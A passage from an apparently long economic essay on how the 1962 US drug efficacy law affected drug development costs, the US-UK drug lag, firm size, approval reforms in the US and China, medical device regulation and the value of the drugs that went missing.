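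In another version, Grabowski and colleagues replaced the single step in 1962 with the average time the FDA took to approve a new compound, which rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967 on. The coefficient on the logarithm of this time is −0.46, so the cost of a drug rose by a factor of (27 ÷ 7)^0.46, or 1.86. The approval times come from an unpublished dissertation, and the economists called the data crude. The data also cover only approved drugs, so they leave out the cost of candidates that firms gave up on.

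Drugs also took longer to develop over time. When Grabowski and colleagues replaced Baily's fixed five-year lag with one that grew from 2.5 years to 8, the two estimates fell slightly, to 2.16 and 1.83. But if the law caused some of the extra delay, the new estimates leave out part of its effect.

Across all versions of the economists' estimate, the law raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which they describe as more than a third of the total increase. A doubling can be such a small share because the causes multiply. For example, a factor of 2 and a factor of 3 together make a sixfold rise, and the factor of 2 accounts for 39 percent of that rise on a logarithmic scale. The economists conclude that the law "probably, at a minimum, doubled" the cost, which is slightly stronger than the low end of their range supports.

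For a given research budget, these factors mean 44 to 57 percent fewer new drugs. Peltzman had attributed the whole 61 percent fall in new drugs to the law, and Baily's equation had given a cost factor of 3.8. The law may also have reduced research budgets, which this method does not measure. Grabowski and colleagues cite David Schwartzman's estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for the drugs of 1966–72. Such a fall would eventually lead firms to spend less on research than they otherwise would have. The economists tried to estimate this effect, but most of their results were not statistically significant.

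### How good a control Britain was

The comparison understates the American law's effect, partly because Britain tightened its own rules in 1963. Grabowski and colleagues treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, so any harm from the British rules reduces the harm they attribute to the American law.

To test whether the British rules mattered, they added a step in 1963 to the British trend and found no statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence that the rules had no effect, because they had only 11 years of data. The estimated step raised the cost of a British drug by a factor of about 1.4, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 30 percent to nearly a tripling, so the British rules could have had no effect or as large an effect as the American law.

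British firms also sold drugs in the United States, so American rules made some British research more expensive. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, say the 1978 estimates are probably conservative for this reason. The United States was the largest drug market, so its rules affected which drugs were worth developing in every country.

Other national differences could make the estimate too high. From 1961, the British Ministry of Health could negotiate the price of any patented drug with large sales. Grabowski and colleagues thought this would affect how much firms spent on research but not how productive the spending was. But a firm that expects lower prices may drop its least promising projects first, which would raise the average productivity of the rest. British productivity would then have held up for reasons unrelated to safety or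 efficacy rules, and the comparison would overstate the effect of the American law. However, Grabowski and colleagues found no sign in the American data that productivity depended on the size of the research budget.

Lawsuits could distort the comparison in a similar way. Danzon and Keuffel describe liability suits as an indirect and growing form of drug regulation in the United States. If American firms did more testing in the 1960s because they feared being sued, and British firms did not, the comparison would wrongly attribute the extra cost to the 1962 law. Nobody has measured how large this effect was.

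The starting point is also uncertain, because the British productivity figures begin in 1960, only two years before the law. If British productivity in 1960–61 was unusually high, and a typical figure would have been a quarter lower, the British decline would be 2.1-fold and the American decline would be 2.8 times as large. If a typical figure would have been a quarter higher, the American decline would be 1.7 times as large. The estimated British trend varies less, at 16 percent a year if it starts in 1961 and 15 percent if it starts in 1962. But a trend that starts in 1962 cannot show whether British productivity also dropped suddenly around that time.

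The early American counts may be a bigger problem. The American data come from de Haen, whose figures are about twice the FDA's for 1959–62 but only about a fifth higher for 1967–70. If the FDA's records are more accurate, and the discrepancy is as large for drugs discovered in American laboratories as for all new drugs, the American decline was about 3.6-fold instead of sixfold, and only 1.3 times the British decline. But de Haen also supplied most of the British counts. If those overstate the early years by as much, the ratio of the American decline to the British one returns to about 2.

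The best single estimate is still that the 1962 law doubled the cost of a new drug. Unlike Peltzman's forecast, the comparison with Britain removes much of the effect of depleted research opportunities, thalidomide and better toxicology. But it covers only two countries, with two years of early data for one of them, so it cannot rule out a much smaller effect.

### The drug lag

Research productivity is a poor guide to when patients can get a drug. Wardell, who directed a centre that studied drug development at the University of Rochester, measured the drug lag by comparing when the same drugs went on sale in Britain and the United States. He chose Britain because its medical standards were similar and it was the only other English-speaking country that developed many drugs.

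Wardell and Lasagna compare the introduction of new drugs in the two countries in nine areas of medicine from 1962 to 1971. Of 180 new drugs, 82 had reached both countries by the end of 1971. Britain had 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States had 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 reached both in the same year. When American leads are offset against British ones, the average drug reached Americans only about nine months later than it reached the British.

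Most of the difference was in the 98 drugs that only one of the two countries had, 77 in Britain and 21 in the United States. These drugs have no measurable lag, because nobody knew in 1971 when or whether they would reach the other country. The average lag of nine months is too low because it leaves out drugs that would arrive much later. It is also unclear how many of the 77 the FDA had kept out, and how many their makers had never tried to sell in the United States.

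Some of the delayed drugs were important. Rifampin, one of the least toxic of the highly effective treatments for tuberculosis, reached 50 other countries before the United States, where 6,292 people died of the disease in 1968. Cromolyn sodium, which prevents some asthma attacks, reached the United States five and a half years after it went on sale in Britain. Wardell and Lasagna say the United States was the 56th country to get it, while Wardell later wrote that it was the 65th, so such rankings are approximate. They can also exaggerate the lag, since a country can come 50th only a few months after most of the others.

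For some drugs, the delay was in approving particular uses. Propranolol, which reduces the workload of the heart, went on sale in Britain in about 1965. It went on sale in the United States three years later, but only for minor uses. The FDA did not approve it for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) until 1973, and had still not approved it for high blood pressure in 1975. American doctors could legally prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but doing so could weaken their defence in a malpractice suit, and the manufacturer could not give them instructions for that use.

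To estimate what patients lost, Wardell and Lasagna asked British specialists what they would do without the newer drugs. For severe flare-ups of a chronic kidney infection, specialists often chose co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that Americans could not yet get. They expected a little over half of their patients to do as well without it, 11 percent to need hospitalization and 7 percent to face a greater risk of kidney damage. Although these are opinions from doctors who already preferred the drug, they suggest that existing drugs were an adequate substitute for many patients but not all.

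Britain had a benzodiazepine sleeping pill five years before the United States. Benzodiazepines are much safer in overdose than the older barbiturates. Wardell and Lasagna estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills in those five years, and that a third of these deaths, about 1,200, were preventable.

The one-third figure comes from New Zealand, where one of the new drugs had reached that share of sleeping-pill use. But New Zealand's poisons centre had also written to every doctor to recommend the drug. Americans could already buy Valium and Librium, which belong to the same family, though the FDA had not approved them as sleeping pills. Faster approval alone would probably have saved far fewer than 1,200 people.

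Fewer new drugs also means fewer injuries from new drugs. Wardell and Lasagna found only three drugs sold in Britain but not in the United States that Britain later withdrew or restricted because of side effects. They thought the damage from these was small. They also cited a study of more than 6,000 hospital patients in which treatment caused 27 deaths, only two of them involving new or recent drugs. The study is weak evidence of how much harm the United States avoided, because it was North American, and a country that lets in few new drugs will have few deaths from them.

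### The FDA's reply and the causes of delay

Wardell, a critic of the FDA, summarises its answers in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979). The agency's commissioners first denied that there was a lag. The agency then argued that the lag was beneficial because it had protected Americans from toxic drugs, or unimportant because Americans had adequate substitutes.

The FDA cited practolol, a heart drug related to propranolol, as an example of a toxic drug that Americans had been spared. Wardell replied that practolol prevented deaths after heart attacks and, if used in the best way, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year. He accepted that the drug was toxic but thought the harm small and controllable. He also argued that substitutes with the same average effect can help different patients. If two drugs each work for a different half of patients, doctors with both drugs can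 treat everyone.

Wardell's argument about patients is plausible, but it doesn't show that the 1962 law caused the lag. He thought it was reasonable to require proof of efficacy, and mostly blamed the way the FDA interpreted the requirement and the judgement of individual reviewers. According to his article, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, and approvals resumed under the same law after new managers took over the responsible division. He also reports that the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that approval took an average of 34 months in 1979, when the legal limit was six. The auditors thought most of the remedies were better working practices at the FDA and in the industry.

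According to Wardell, the drug company Squibb wanted in 1969 to test whether ordinary doses of aspirin would prevent further heart attacks. An FDA reviewer demanded more animal studies and the world's literature on aspirin, and the firm dropped the project. Five years later, the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million trial to answer the same question. The 1962 law gave the FDA its power over clinical trials but did not require it to make these demands. The measured lag therefore reflects both the statute and how particular officials applied it.

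### Whether the lag lasted

The gap began to narrow soon after 1971. Wardell and Lasagna found that the British lead in antibacterial drugs had disappeared by mid-1974, although Britain kept its lead in drugs for the stomach and intestines. They credited changes at the FDA. Britain had also made its own approval process more formal in 1971, but they saw no sign yet that this had slowed it down.

The improvement was limited. Wardell found that by March 1979, the number of drugs available only in Britain was still three to four times the number available only in the United States. *The drug lag*, a 1989 update of the comparison, covers 1977 to 1987. The table compares its results with those for the first decade.

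| | 1962–71, Wardell and Lasagna | 1977–87, *The drug lag* |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in both countries, Britain first | 43 | 114 |
| Drugs in both countries, United States first | 25 | 41 |
| Britain's average lead | 2.8 years | 5.1 years |
| United States' average lead | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Drugs only in Britain | 77 | 70 |
| Drugs only in the United States | 21 | 54 |

Compared with the first study, *The drug lag* (1989) found that Americans were missing fewer drugs relative to the British but waiting much longer for the drugs that reached both countries. One probable reason is that the FDA was working through a backlog. A drug that reached Britain in 1970 and the United States in 1980 would count as missing in the first study and as ten years late in the second. The longer delay may therefore partly reflect the arrival of drugs that Americans had previously lacked.

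Other measurements from the 1980s compare the United States with all other countries at once. Econlib, an economics reference site, cites a study by the Center for Drug Development at Tufts University of 46 drugs that the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986. Of these, 72 percent had been available abroad earlier, by an average of 5.5 years. This is a harsher test than the comparison with Britain, because a country compared with dozens of others will trail at least one of them on most drugs, even if its own regulator is no slower than average.

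An average lag also gives a minor drug the same weight as an important one. Danzon and Keuffel cite David Dranove and David Meltzer's finding that the time from a drug's first patent application to its FDA approval rose from 3.5 years in the 1950s to 14 years in the mid-1980s. But firms and the FDA moved important drugs through faster than minor ones, so patients lost less than the average delay implies.

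The lag shrank or reversed in the 1990s. The FDA compared its record with those of three other agencies on 214 new products that entered the world market from 1990 to 1994, and concluded that the United States was ahead. *Drug approval faster in United Kingdom* (1997), a news item about the FDA's analysis, has a headline that contradicts its text. The FDA found 58 drugs approved in both Britain and the United States, and 29 approved only in Britain. It did not consider the 29 of major public health interest to Americans, much the same defence it had used in the 1970s.

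Independent researchers found a similar reversal. In *The Quantity And Quality Of Worldwide New Drug Introductions, 1982–2003*, Grabowski and Wang report that the United States had become the leading country for first launches of new drugs. Danzon and Keuffel, whose figures on first launches run to 2010, agree that the United States has not lagged since the 1990s and may lead the large European markets.

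The United States kept its proof-of-efficacy requirement but sped up its reviews, while Britain and most other rich countries adopted efficacy rules of their own. The drug lag measures only how far one country trails another, so it can disappear because the slower country speeds up or because the faster one slows down. If every country delays drugs by the same five years, the lag is zero even though patients everywhere wait five years longer.

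By the 2000s, launch dates were also a weaker measure of the effects of safety and efficacy rules. Danzon and Keuffel attribute the remaining differences in launch dates between the United States and Europe mainly to price controls. Some countries base their prices on those in other countries, so a firm may delay a launch in a low-price country to protect its prices elsewhere.

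## Later studies of firms, diseases and approval reforms

The 1962 law took effect throughout the United States at once, so a before-and-after comparison rests on a single event, and including Britain adds only one more country. Later researchers looked for differences within a single system. An agency may review one class of drug more slowly than another, an expensive rule may hurt small firms more than large ones, and regulators sometimes relax the rules for some products but not others. If the number of new products then changes more in one group than in another, a cause that affects both groups alike, such as a public scare, cannot explain the difference.

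### Disease areas

Wiggins (1979), in *Product quality regulation and innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, used 1970s data on individual therapeutic classes (groups of drugs for similar conditions) to estimate two effects of regulation. The direct effect is that firms get fewer drugs from a given research budget. The indirect effect is that firms cut that budget because research is less profitable. Grabowski and colleagues had been able to measure only the direct effect.

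The two effects multiply. If regulation cut the number of drugs per research dollar by 40 percent and research spending by 20 percent, firms would introduce 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 times as many drugs as before, a fall of 52 percent. A study that measured only the direct effect would miss nearly a quarter of that fall.

Danzon and Keuffel report that Wiggins, in a 1981 article, found that the 1962 law greatly increased the research cost of a new drug, with significant differences between drug classes. But when he broke down the fall in new drugs around 1962 by class, he found strong evidence that something other than regulation had started it. These findings are compatible, because stricter rules could have kept the number of new drugs low a decade later without having started the decline. If Wiggins is right about what started it, Peltzman's estimate is harder to defend.

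*Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) compares the FDA's average review time in each disease category with the number of drugs firms were developing there. The economists calculated review times from the 171 drugs the FDA approved from 1999 to 2005, then counted the drugs in development in 2006 in 216 matching categories. The average review took 466 days, and the average category had about nine drugs in development. Categories with twice the review time had about six fewer drugs, which the economists translate into roughly one fewer drug for every three extra months of review.

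Slow reviews may not be why some diseases have few drug projects, since a disease that scientists understand poorly could have both long reviews and few projects. To allow for this, Chorniy and colleagues controlled for how complex each drug was, measured by the length of the FDA's review documents (148 to 1,271 pages), and for how many people each disease kills or disables. They were partly reassured by a study of the FDA's divisions, in which neurology took nearly 600 days per drug while the cancer and antiviral divisions took under 200. That gap seemed to come largely from how efficiently the divisions worked. Still, they accept that complexity could explain part of their result.

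The size of the estimate suggests that it reflects more than delay. Doubling the average review adds about 15 months to a process that already takes many years, and it is hard to believe that this would eliminate two-thirds of the projects. Chorniy and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by John A. Vernon and co-authors, who followed the research spending of seven large American companies through the 1990s. When approval times fell by 10 percent, spending rose by 0.9 to 1.7 percent. At that rate, doubling the review time would reduce spending by roughly 6 to 11 percent. Vernon's estimate rests on only nine yearly observations, so it is also imprecise, but the two results are too far apart for both to measure the effect of delay alone.

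Comparisons between diseases can also mislead when firms move research from one disease to another. If two disease categories have 20 projects each, and the FDA speeds up reviews in one of them, firms might move five projects there from the other. The categories would then have 25 and 15 projects, a gap of ten, although the industry would still have 40 in total. A burden that falls equally on every disease creates the opposite problem, because it reduces research everywhere and leaves no gap to measure. The requirement to prove efficacy applied to all new drugs, so a comparison of disease areas can detect only the part of its effect that differed among them.

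### Small firms and large ones

In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon examined which firms were still introducing new drugs. They measured each firm's output by the sales of its new chemical entities in their first three full years on the market, so that widely used drugs counted for more.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
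| Firms that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Early sales of new drugs, $ million | 1,220 | 739 | 727 |
| Share of these sales from the four largest drug firms | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| The same firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The number of innovating firms would have fallen even if the law had affected every firm equally. If chance had eliminated two out of every three new drugs, about two-thirds of the firms with a single new drug would have had none left, while a firm with ten would almost certainly have kept at least one.

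Chance is a less convincing explanation for the growth in the four largest firms' share, because random losses would on average leave that share unchanged. However, with only 76 new drugs, a few best-sellers could change it considerably. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the growth to the law, because the share hardly changed in the first four years after 1962 and then nearly doubled. The law may have taken several years to have an effect because firms were finishing projects they had started under the old rules, or some other change in the late 1960s may have favoured large firms.

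Grabowski and Vernon thought that large multinational firms could better bear the higher costs and risks and could move some of their work abroad. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American discoveries that went on sale in Britain were already on sale in the United States. By 1972–74 only 28.5 percent were, and 43 percent were not yet available to Americans. Until 1966, fifteen large firms that did 80 percent of the industry's research in the United States tested virtually all their new compounds at home first. In 1974 they tested about half of them abroad first.

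The FDA was reluctant to accept foreign trials, so a company that tested a drug abroad usually had to repeat the work at home. Testing abroad was still worthwhile because most compounds failed in human testing, and a firm could discard the failures there and run American trials only for the survivors. The United States banned the export of unapproved drugs, so a company that wanted to sell one abroad had to manufacture it there. Each of the eight most innovative firms of 1967–71 had factories in at least eight foreign countries. A small American firm could license its drug to a foreign company, but negotiating the deal took time and money. Some of the drugs missing from American counts were therefore on sale in other countries, and large firms were best placed to sell them there.

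In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Thomas extended his earlier comparison with Britain, done with Grabowski and Vernon, by separating firms by the size of their research budgets. He found that FDA regulation caused "devastating" losses of research productivity at small American firms. The largest firms lost only a little and apparently gained overall, because they faced less competition and their extra sales more than made up for the loss.

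If Thomas is right, the doubled cost of a new drug in the 1978 study is an average that describes few firms. But the comparison with Britain may not control for causes that hurt small firms everywhere. A set of modern toxicology tests costs a company with one drug as much as it costs a company with ten, which would have hurt small firms whatever Congress did.

The pattern has often led economists to suspect that large firms control the regulator. George Stigler argued in the 1970s that observers should infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it, whatever its stated aims. By that reasoning, a rule that ruins small firms and enriches large ones looks like one the large firms obtained.

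Daniel Carpenter disagreed. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled an agency that has no favourites and faces firms of equal quality and equal political influence. The agency watches evidence on a drug accumulate and decides at each moment whether to approve it or wait. Approving a dangerous drug would damage its reputation, and withdrawing the drug later would not repair the damage. Carpenter writes the harm observed by time *t* as

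X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random variation and σ is how large that variation is. As time passes, the steady accumulation of μt stands out more clearly from the noise. The agency approves the drug once the benefit of doing so exceeds the expected damage to its reputation plus the value of waiting to learn more.

A firm with many past applications does better under this system because the agency already knows how the firm works. As a simplified example, suppose the agency needs ten units of information before it will approve a drug, and each month of review provides one. If it starts with one unit about a newcomer and five about an established firm, the newcomer's drug takes nine months to approve and the established firm's takes five. The established firm keeps this advantage even if its safety record is slightly worse than average, because the agency can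 be fairly sure how bad the record is.

In the model, large firms also benefit from patient pressure. Patients press hardest for approval when they have no treatment, so the agency moves quickly on the first drug for a disease and more slowly on later ones, even better ones. Large firms have the money to enter early. A one-year delay may also bankrupt a start-up but do little harm to a company with 30 other products.

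Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested these explanations on 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Earlier academic studies had looked only at drugs that won approval. Carpenter and colleagues included those that did not, and found that large firms then had an even greater advantage. Familiarity and early entry accounted for as much as 70 percent of this advantage, and familiarity alone for 30 to 55 percent. Lobbying budgets and other signs of political influence had no consistent effect. The researchers admit a flaw in their method, which treats unapproved drugs as still waiting for a decision, although many were worse drugs.

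Carpenter's argument offers an explanation for Thomas's finding that large firms do better. If he is right, replacing a biased regulator with a neutral one would not help small firms much, but hiring more reviewers might. Danzon and Keuffel cite Mary Olson's finding that firm characteristics stopped predicting review times after 1992, when companies began to pay fees that allowed the FDA to hire more staff. This removed an advantage large firms had in review, but they can still pay for trials more easily than small firms can.

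### Faster reviews in the United States and China

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid the FDA fees to review their applications, and the agency agreed to decide faster. Its later targets were six months for drugs that addressed an unmet medical need (priority drugs) and ten months for the rest. Danzon and Keuffel report that the median approval time fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 in 2003 for priority drugs, but only from 27.2 to 23.1 months for other drugs.

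The user fee law also took effect nationwide on a single date, after review times had begun to fall. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Regulation for Innovation* that Ernst Berndt and co-authors allowed for this earlier trend and credited the law with about two-thirds of the reduction in review times between 1991 and 2002.

Tomas Philipson and co-authors (2008) used sales data to value the time saved. Chorniy and colleagues summarise their results as a gain of $14 billion to $31 billion, of which consumers received $7 billion to $20 billion and companies the rest. This is the value of getting the same drugs sooner. Philipson and co-authors did not estimate how many additional drugs firms might have developed because they expected quicker decisions. The annual totals show no sign of many additional drugs. The number of new molecular entities stayed fairly flat from 1980 to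 2011, although research spending rose steadily, but nobody knows how many new drugs firms would have introduced without the fees.

Faster reviews may also let through more harmful drugs. Olson estimated that the user fee law led to 60 to 84 percent more reports of serious adverse reactions. But even on her most pessimistic assumptions, the harm offset only 8 percent of the gain in years of life. The General Accounting Office found no significant change in how often drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, but it did not control for other causes.

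China's 2015 reform is a better test of whether firms respond to delay, because delays fell more for some types of drug than for others. A Chinese company needed the regulator's permission before it could test a drug on people. In the United States, a company can start if the FDA does not object within 30 days. In 2014 the Chinese agency received 8,868 applications of all kinds, finished reviewing 5,261 and had a backlog of 18,597. It then introduced user fees modeled on the American ones and increased its reviewing staff from about 70 to about 800 by 2018.

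Jia and colleagues compared 109 categories of drugs by how much their approval times fell between 2012–14 and 2015–17. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes between groups over the same years so that growth common to the whole industry cancels out. This matters because applications to begin trials in China grew by more than 30 percent a year throughout the 2010s. A category whose approval time fell by 227 days more than another's had 68 percent more approved applications in 2018–21. Before the reform, the categories whose approvals later sped up had not been growing faster than the others.

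New companies supplied about half of the increase. They also accounted for most of the gain in originality, which Jia and colleagues measured by whether a drug acted on a biological target that American firms had not already used. Drugs within a given category did not become more original, but the average rose because the newcomers were more inventive than existing firms. This suggests that the long waits had kept out some of the best potential entrants. It also agrees with Thomas's finding that regulation burdens firms with little money the most.

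Part of the 68 percent increase may come from how applications were counted. Jia and colleagues counted them when the agency approved them, so faster approvals would have raised the total for a while even if firms had applied no more often. Clinical trials also increased at every stage, which makes this less of a concern, although trials need the agency's approval too. Few of the new drugs had reached the final application for sale when the economists wrote, and it was too early to know how many would work.

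Besides changing the waiting time, the Chinese agency published its criteria, gave priority to important drugs, and raised fees and the penalties for falsified data. Jia and colleagues treat all these changes as one policy and do not separate their effects. Some rules became stricter while innovation increased, so the reform is better evidence about competent administration than about lighter regulation.

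Under both reforms, American and Chinese firms still had to prove that a drug works by running trials in several stages, but they waited less time for a decision. American drugs in the 1990s took an average of about 90 months to go from the first human test to approval, so the eight months saved on priority drugs were about 9 percent of that time. DiMasi, whose estimates of drug costs Danzon and Keuffel use, calculated that shortening every phase of clinical trials by a quarter would reduce the cost of a new drug by 16 percent. The 1962 law added both a longer wait and more trials, and the later reforms can help estimate only the effect of the wait.

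### Easier approval for medical devices

Comparing classes of medical devices comes closer to testing the effect of the proof requirement. Since 1976 the FDA has sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices usually need clinical evidence before sale. Class II devices usually need only be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and makers of Class I devices generally just register their factories. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

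Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes research by Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School on 30 years of FDA data. The first device of a new kind spent about 34 percent longer in the approval process than the first competitor to follow it. The extra wait used up 16 to 21 percent of the pioneer's expected time alone on the market, and smaller firms were less likely to go first. Carpenter found the opposite for drugs, where the first treatment for a disease moved through approval fastest. Stern suggests that timely FDA guidelines would remove some of the uncertainty.

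The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class after learning more about it. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied these moves from 1980 to 2015. He compared each affected type with similar types whose class did not change, types that the FDA moved later, and types that served a similar purpose. The timing of the moves was hard to predict. Soft contact lenses, for example, moved to Class II in 1994 after nearly a decade of deliberation. He left out moves that a manufacturer had petitioned for, because firms that ask for an easier rule probably have a product ready. The long-run effect on patents was more than twice as large for the petitioned moves.

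After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to the comparison groups, and patents received more citations. The largest increases came from small firms with little experience of the FDA. Rogers found no effect on similar device types that stayed in their old class, so firms had probably not just shifted work away from those devices, although they may have taken money from unrelated projects.

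If the 1962 law doubled the cost of a new drug, repealing it would let firms develop twice as many with the same money. Rogers's increases are larger, and they also reflect money that easier approval attracted, which is the indirect effect that Wiggins tried to measure for drugs.

These percentages start from small numbers. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, the economist Matthew Fiedler reports that patents for an affected device type rose by 15 a year from a base of 8, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. He also doubts that the result applies to other Class III devices, because those the FDA chose to downgrade had very different profiles from the rest. The agency lowers a device's class when experience has shown that it is less risky than feared. By then, the agency is learning little from the clinical evidence, and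 the money spent on it is mostly wasted. The unpredictable timing of the downgrades makes the before-and-after comparison fairer, but it does not make the chosen devices typical. Rogers limits his conclusions to improvements in established types of device.

Moves from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on patents, as one would expect, since they removed less of a regulatory burden. The number of new entrants rose by 72 percent, and the prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 percent. Surprisingly, serious injuries and deaths also fell. Rogers's explanation is that companies could no longer defend themselves in lawsuits by showing that they had complied with the Class II rules, so they had more reason to make their products safe. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which fits this explanation, because a small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying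 a ruinous judgment.

The injury data are weak, however. Fiedler points out that the FDA's database began including reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, and that many of the moves to Class I happened around that time. If reporting grew at different rates for different devices, some of the apparent gain in safety could reflect a change in who filed reports. For moves from Class III to Class II, which matter most for innovation, the estimated rise in serious injuries was small and statistically insignificant. The true effect could be zero or an increase that the data are too noisy to detect.

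### Which research firms do

Approval rules can also shift research from some diseases to others. Trials are expensive even when a disease has few patients, so requiring proof of efficacy discourages work on rare diseases more than on common ones. Congress tried to offset this with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which covered drugs for conditions with fewer than 200,000 American patients. It gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of trials and seven years without a competing version of the same compound. Danzon and Keuffel report that by 1998 there were more than five times as many of these drugs as in 1979, while the number of other drugs had not quite doubled. Some of the increase was artificial, because companies also claimed the benefits for narrow uses of drugs with large markets. Still, firms did much more research on rare diseases once the government paid part of the cost, even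 though Congress had not weakened the standard of proof.

A different gap concerns new uses for existing drugs. Metformin went on sale in the United States for diabetes in 1995, and generic versions followed in 2002. Cancer specialists then began to find hints that it might prevent or treat tumours, but no company would pay for a trial. A company that proved the benefit could have patented the new use, but doctors would have prescribed the cheap generic anyway, and suing their patients for infringement would have been impractical.

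In *Missing Markets for Innovation*, Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025) studied new uses of all the new drugs that the FDA approved from 1985 to 2014. About 7 percent of the drugs gained approval for at least one new use in the tenth year before they lost protection from generics. The share fell each year after that and was roughly zero once protection had ended.

Budish and colleagues offer evidence against the ideas that companies ran out of uses to test or hurried to finish everything before generics arrived. Drugs with longer protection gained more new uses, so the extra years led to research that would not otherwise have happened. And when protection ended, firms increased their work on pills that combine the old drug with another one, which the FDA treats as new products with their own protection from generics. Research on the old drug was therefore still useful, and firms did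 the part of it that they could still sell.

The FDA's rules are not the main reason for the missing research. Even without an approval system, if a company had paid for a metformin trial, every other maker of the generic could have used the result without paying for it. An economist who counted new uses and considered only the approval rules could wrongly blame them, the same mistake that critics found in the early studies of the 1962 law.

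Trial requirements do contribute to the loss of research on new uses, though, because they use up patent time. Budish and colleagues used the resulting differences between drugs to measure the effect of patent protection. A longer trial therefore also reduces later research on the same drug, a loss that counts of new chemical entities would not include. They estimate that enforceable rights would have produced 0.1 to 0.4 more new uses per drug, or 200 to 800 across roughly 2,000 drugs, and value the missing research in the trillions of dollars.

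## Whether the missing drugs were worth having

Even if the 1962 law halved the number of new drugs, patients lost little if the missing drugs were ineffective. Kefauver's witnesses thought many new drugs were. A former medical director of a drug company told his hearings that firms "market so many of their failures", and that with luck and good promotion a worthless compound could pass for a wonder drug long enough to make money. If the law mostly stopped such drugs, the fall in the number of new drugs overstates what patients lost, and they may even have benefited.

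### The FDA's claim about important drugs

The FDA defended the law on these grounds at Senate hearings in early 1973. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that the subcommittee's staff saw the hearings as a chance to refute Peltzman, whose findings the economist Milton Friedman had publicised in *Newsweek*. FDA officials told the senators that the total number of new drugs was irrelevant and that important ones were arriving at a steady rate, a claim Schmidt repeated in 1974. Peltzman later replied that the officials had chosen the important drugs by highly subjective criteria, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a statistically significant change.

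Henry Simmons, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, said he knew of no foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" for which Americans had no good alternative. Seidman points out that this is nearly a tautology, because the FDA considered a drug safe and effective only when it had enough evidence to approve it. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearing, challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs but said that his case did not depend on a list, since many of the missing drugs had never been developed anywhere.

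A year later Richard Crout, by then head of the same bureau, told another Senate hearing that he would modify the earlier statement, and that some drugs sold only abroad offered gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience. He still opposed repealing the law.

Prescriptions are a less subjective measure of importance than a list drawn up by officials. Peltzman counted a new chemical entity (NCE) as important if it won at least 1 percent of prescriptions in a sizeable category of drugs. In the year after launch, a year's important NCEs made up 1.58 percent of all prescriptions in 1960–62 and 0.57 percent in 1964–69. That 64 percent drop is about as steep as the fall in the number of new drugs, so the law does not seem to have stopped only drugs that few doctors wanted.

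These figures leave out diuretics and oral contraceptives, however. Firms had more or less invented both categories just before 1960, so Peltzman had no older drugs to compare them with. With them included, the share fell by only a third, from 1.77 to 1.18 percent. Since the number of new drugs fell by about 61 percent, the average new drug would then have been about 70 percent more widely used than before the law, which is roughly what the FDA's claim implies. Peltzman warned against this reading. Most of the later success of these two categories came in the first three years after the law, from research that firms had done under the old rules, and by 1967–70 the share was down to 0.36 percent. His warning is reasonable, but a burst of very popular drugs ends eventually with or without such a law, so the law doesn't explain all of the low figure for the late 1960s.

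### How Peltzman valued the loss

Doctors might prescribe a useless drug widely, at least for a while, so a drug's popularity does not establish its worth. Peltzman therefore used buyers' later behaviour to evaluate their earlier behaviour. He treated the doctor and patient as one buyer and measured a drug's benefit by its consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay for it and what they actually pay.

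Suppose a new drug costs $5 a prescription, and three patients think it is worth $10, $8 and $6 to them. All three buy it and expect to gain $5, $3 and $1, a total consumer surplus of $9. Now suppose the maker exaggerated, and each patient learns from experience that the drug is worth $2 less than it seemed. The third patient paid $5 for something worth $4, so he has lost $1 and stops buying it. The other two keep buying it and gain $4 a year between them.

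A regulator who exposed the exaggeration before launch would have saved patients $1, while one who kept the drug off the market would have saved them the same $1 but cost them $4 a year. If experience instead confirms the patients' first impression, all three keep buying, no money is wasted, and keeping the drug out costs them $9 a year.

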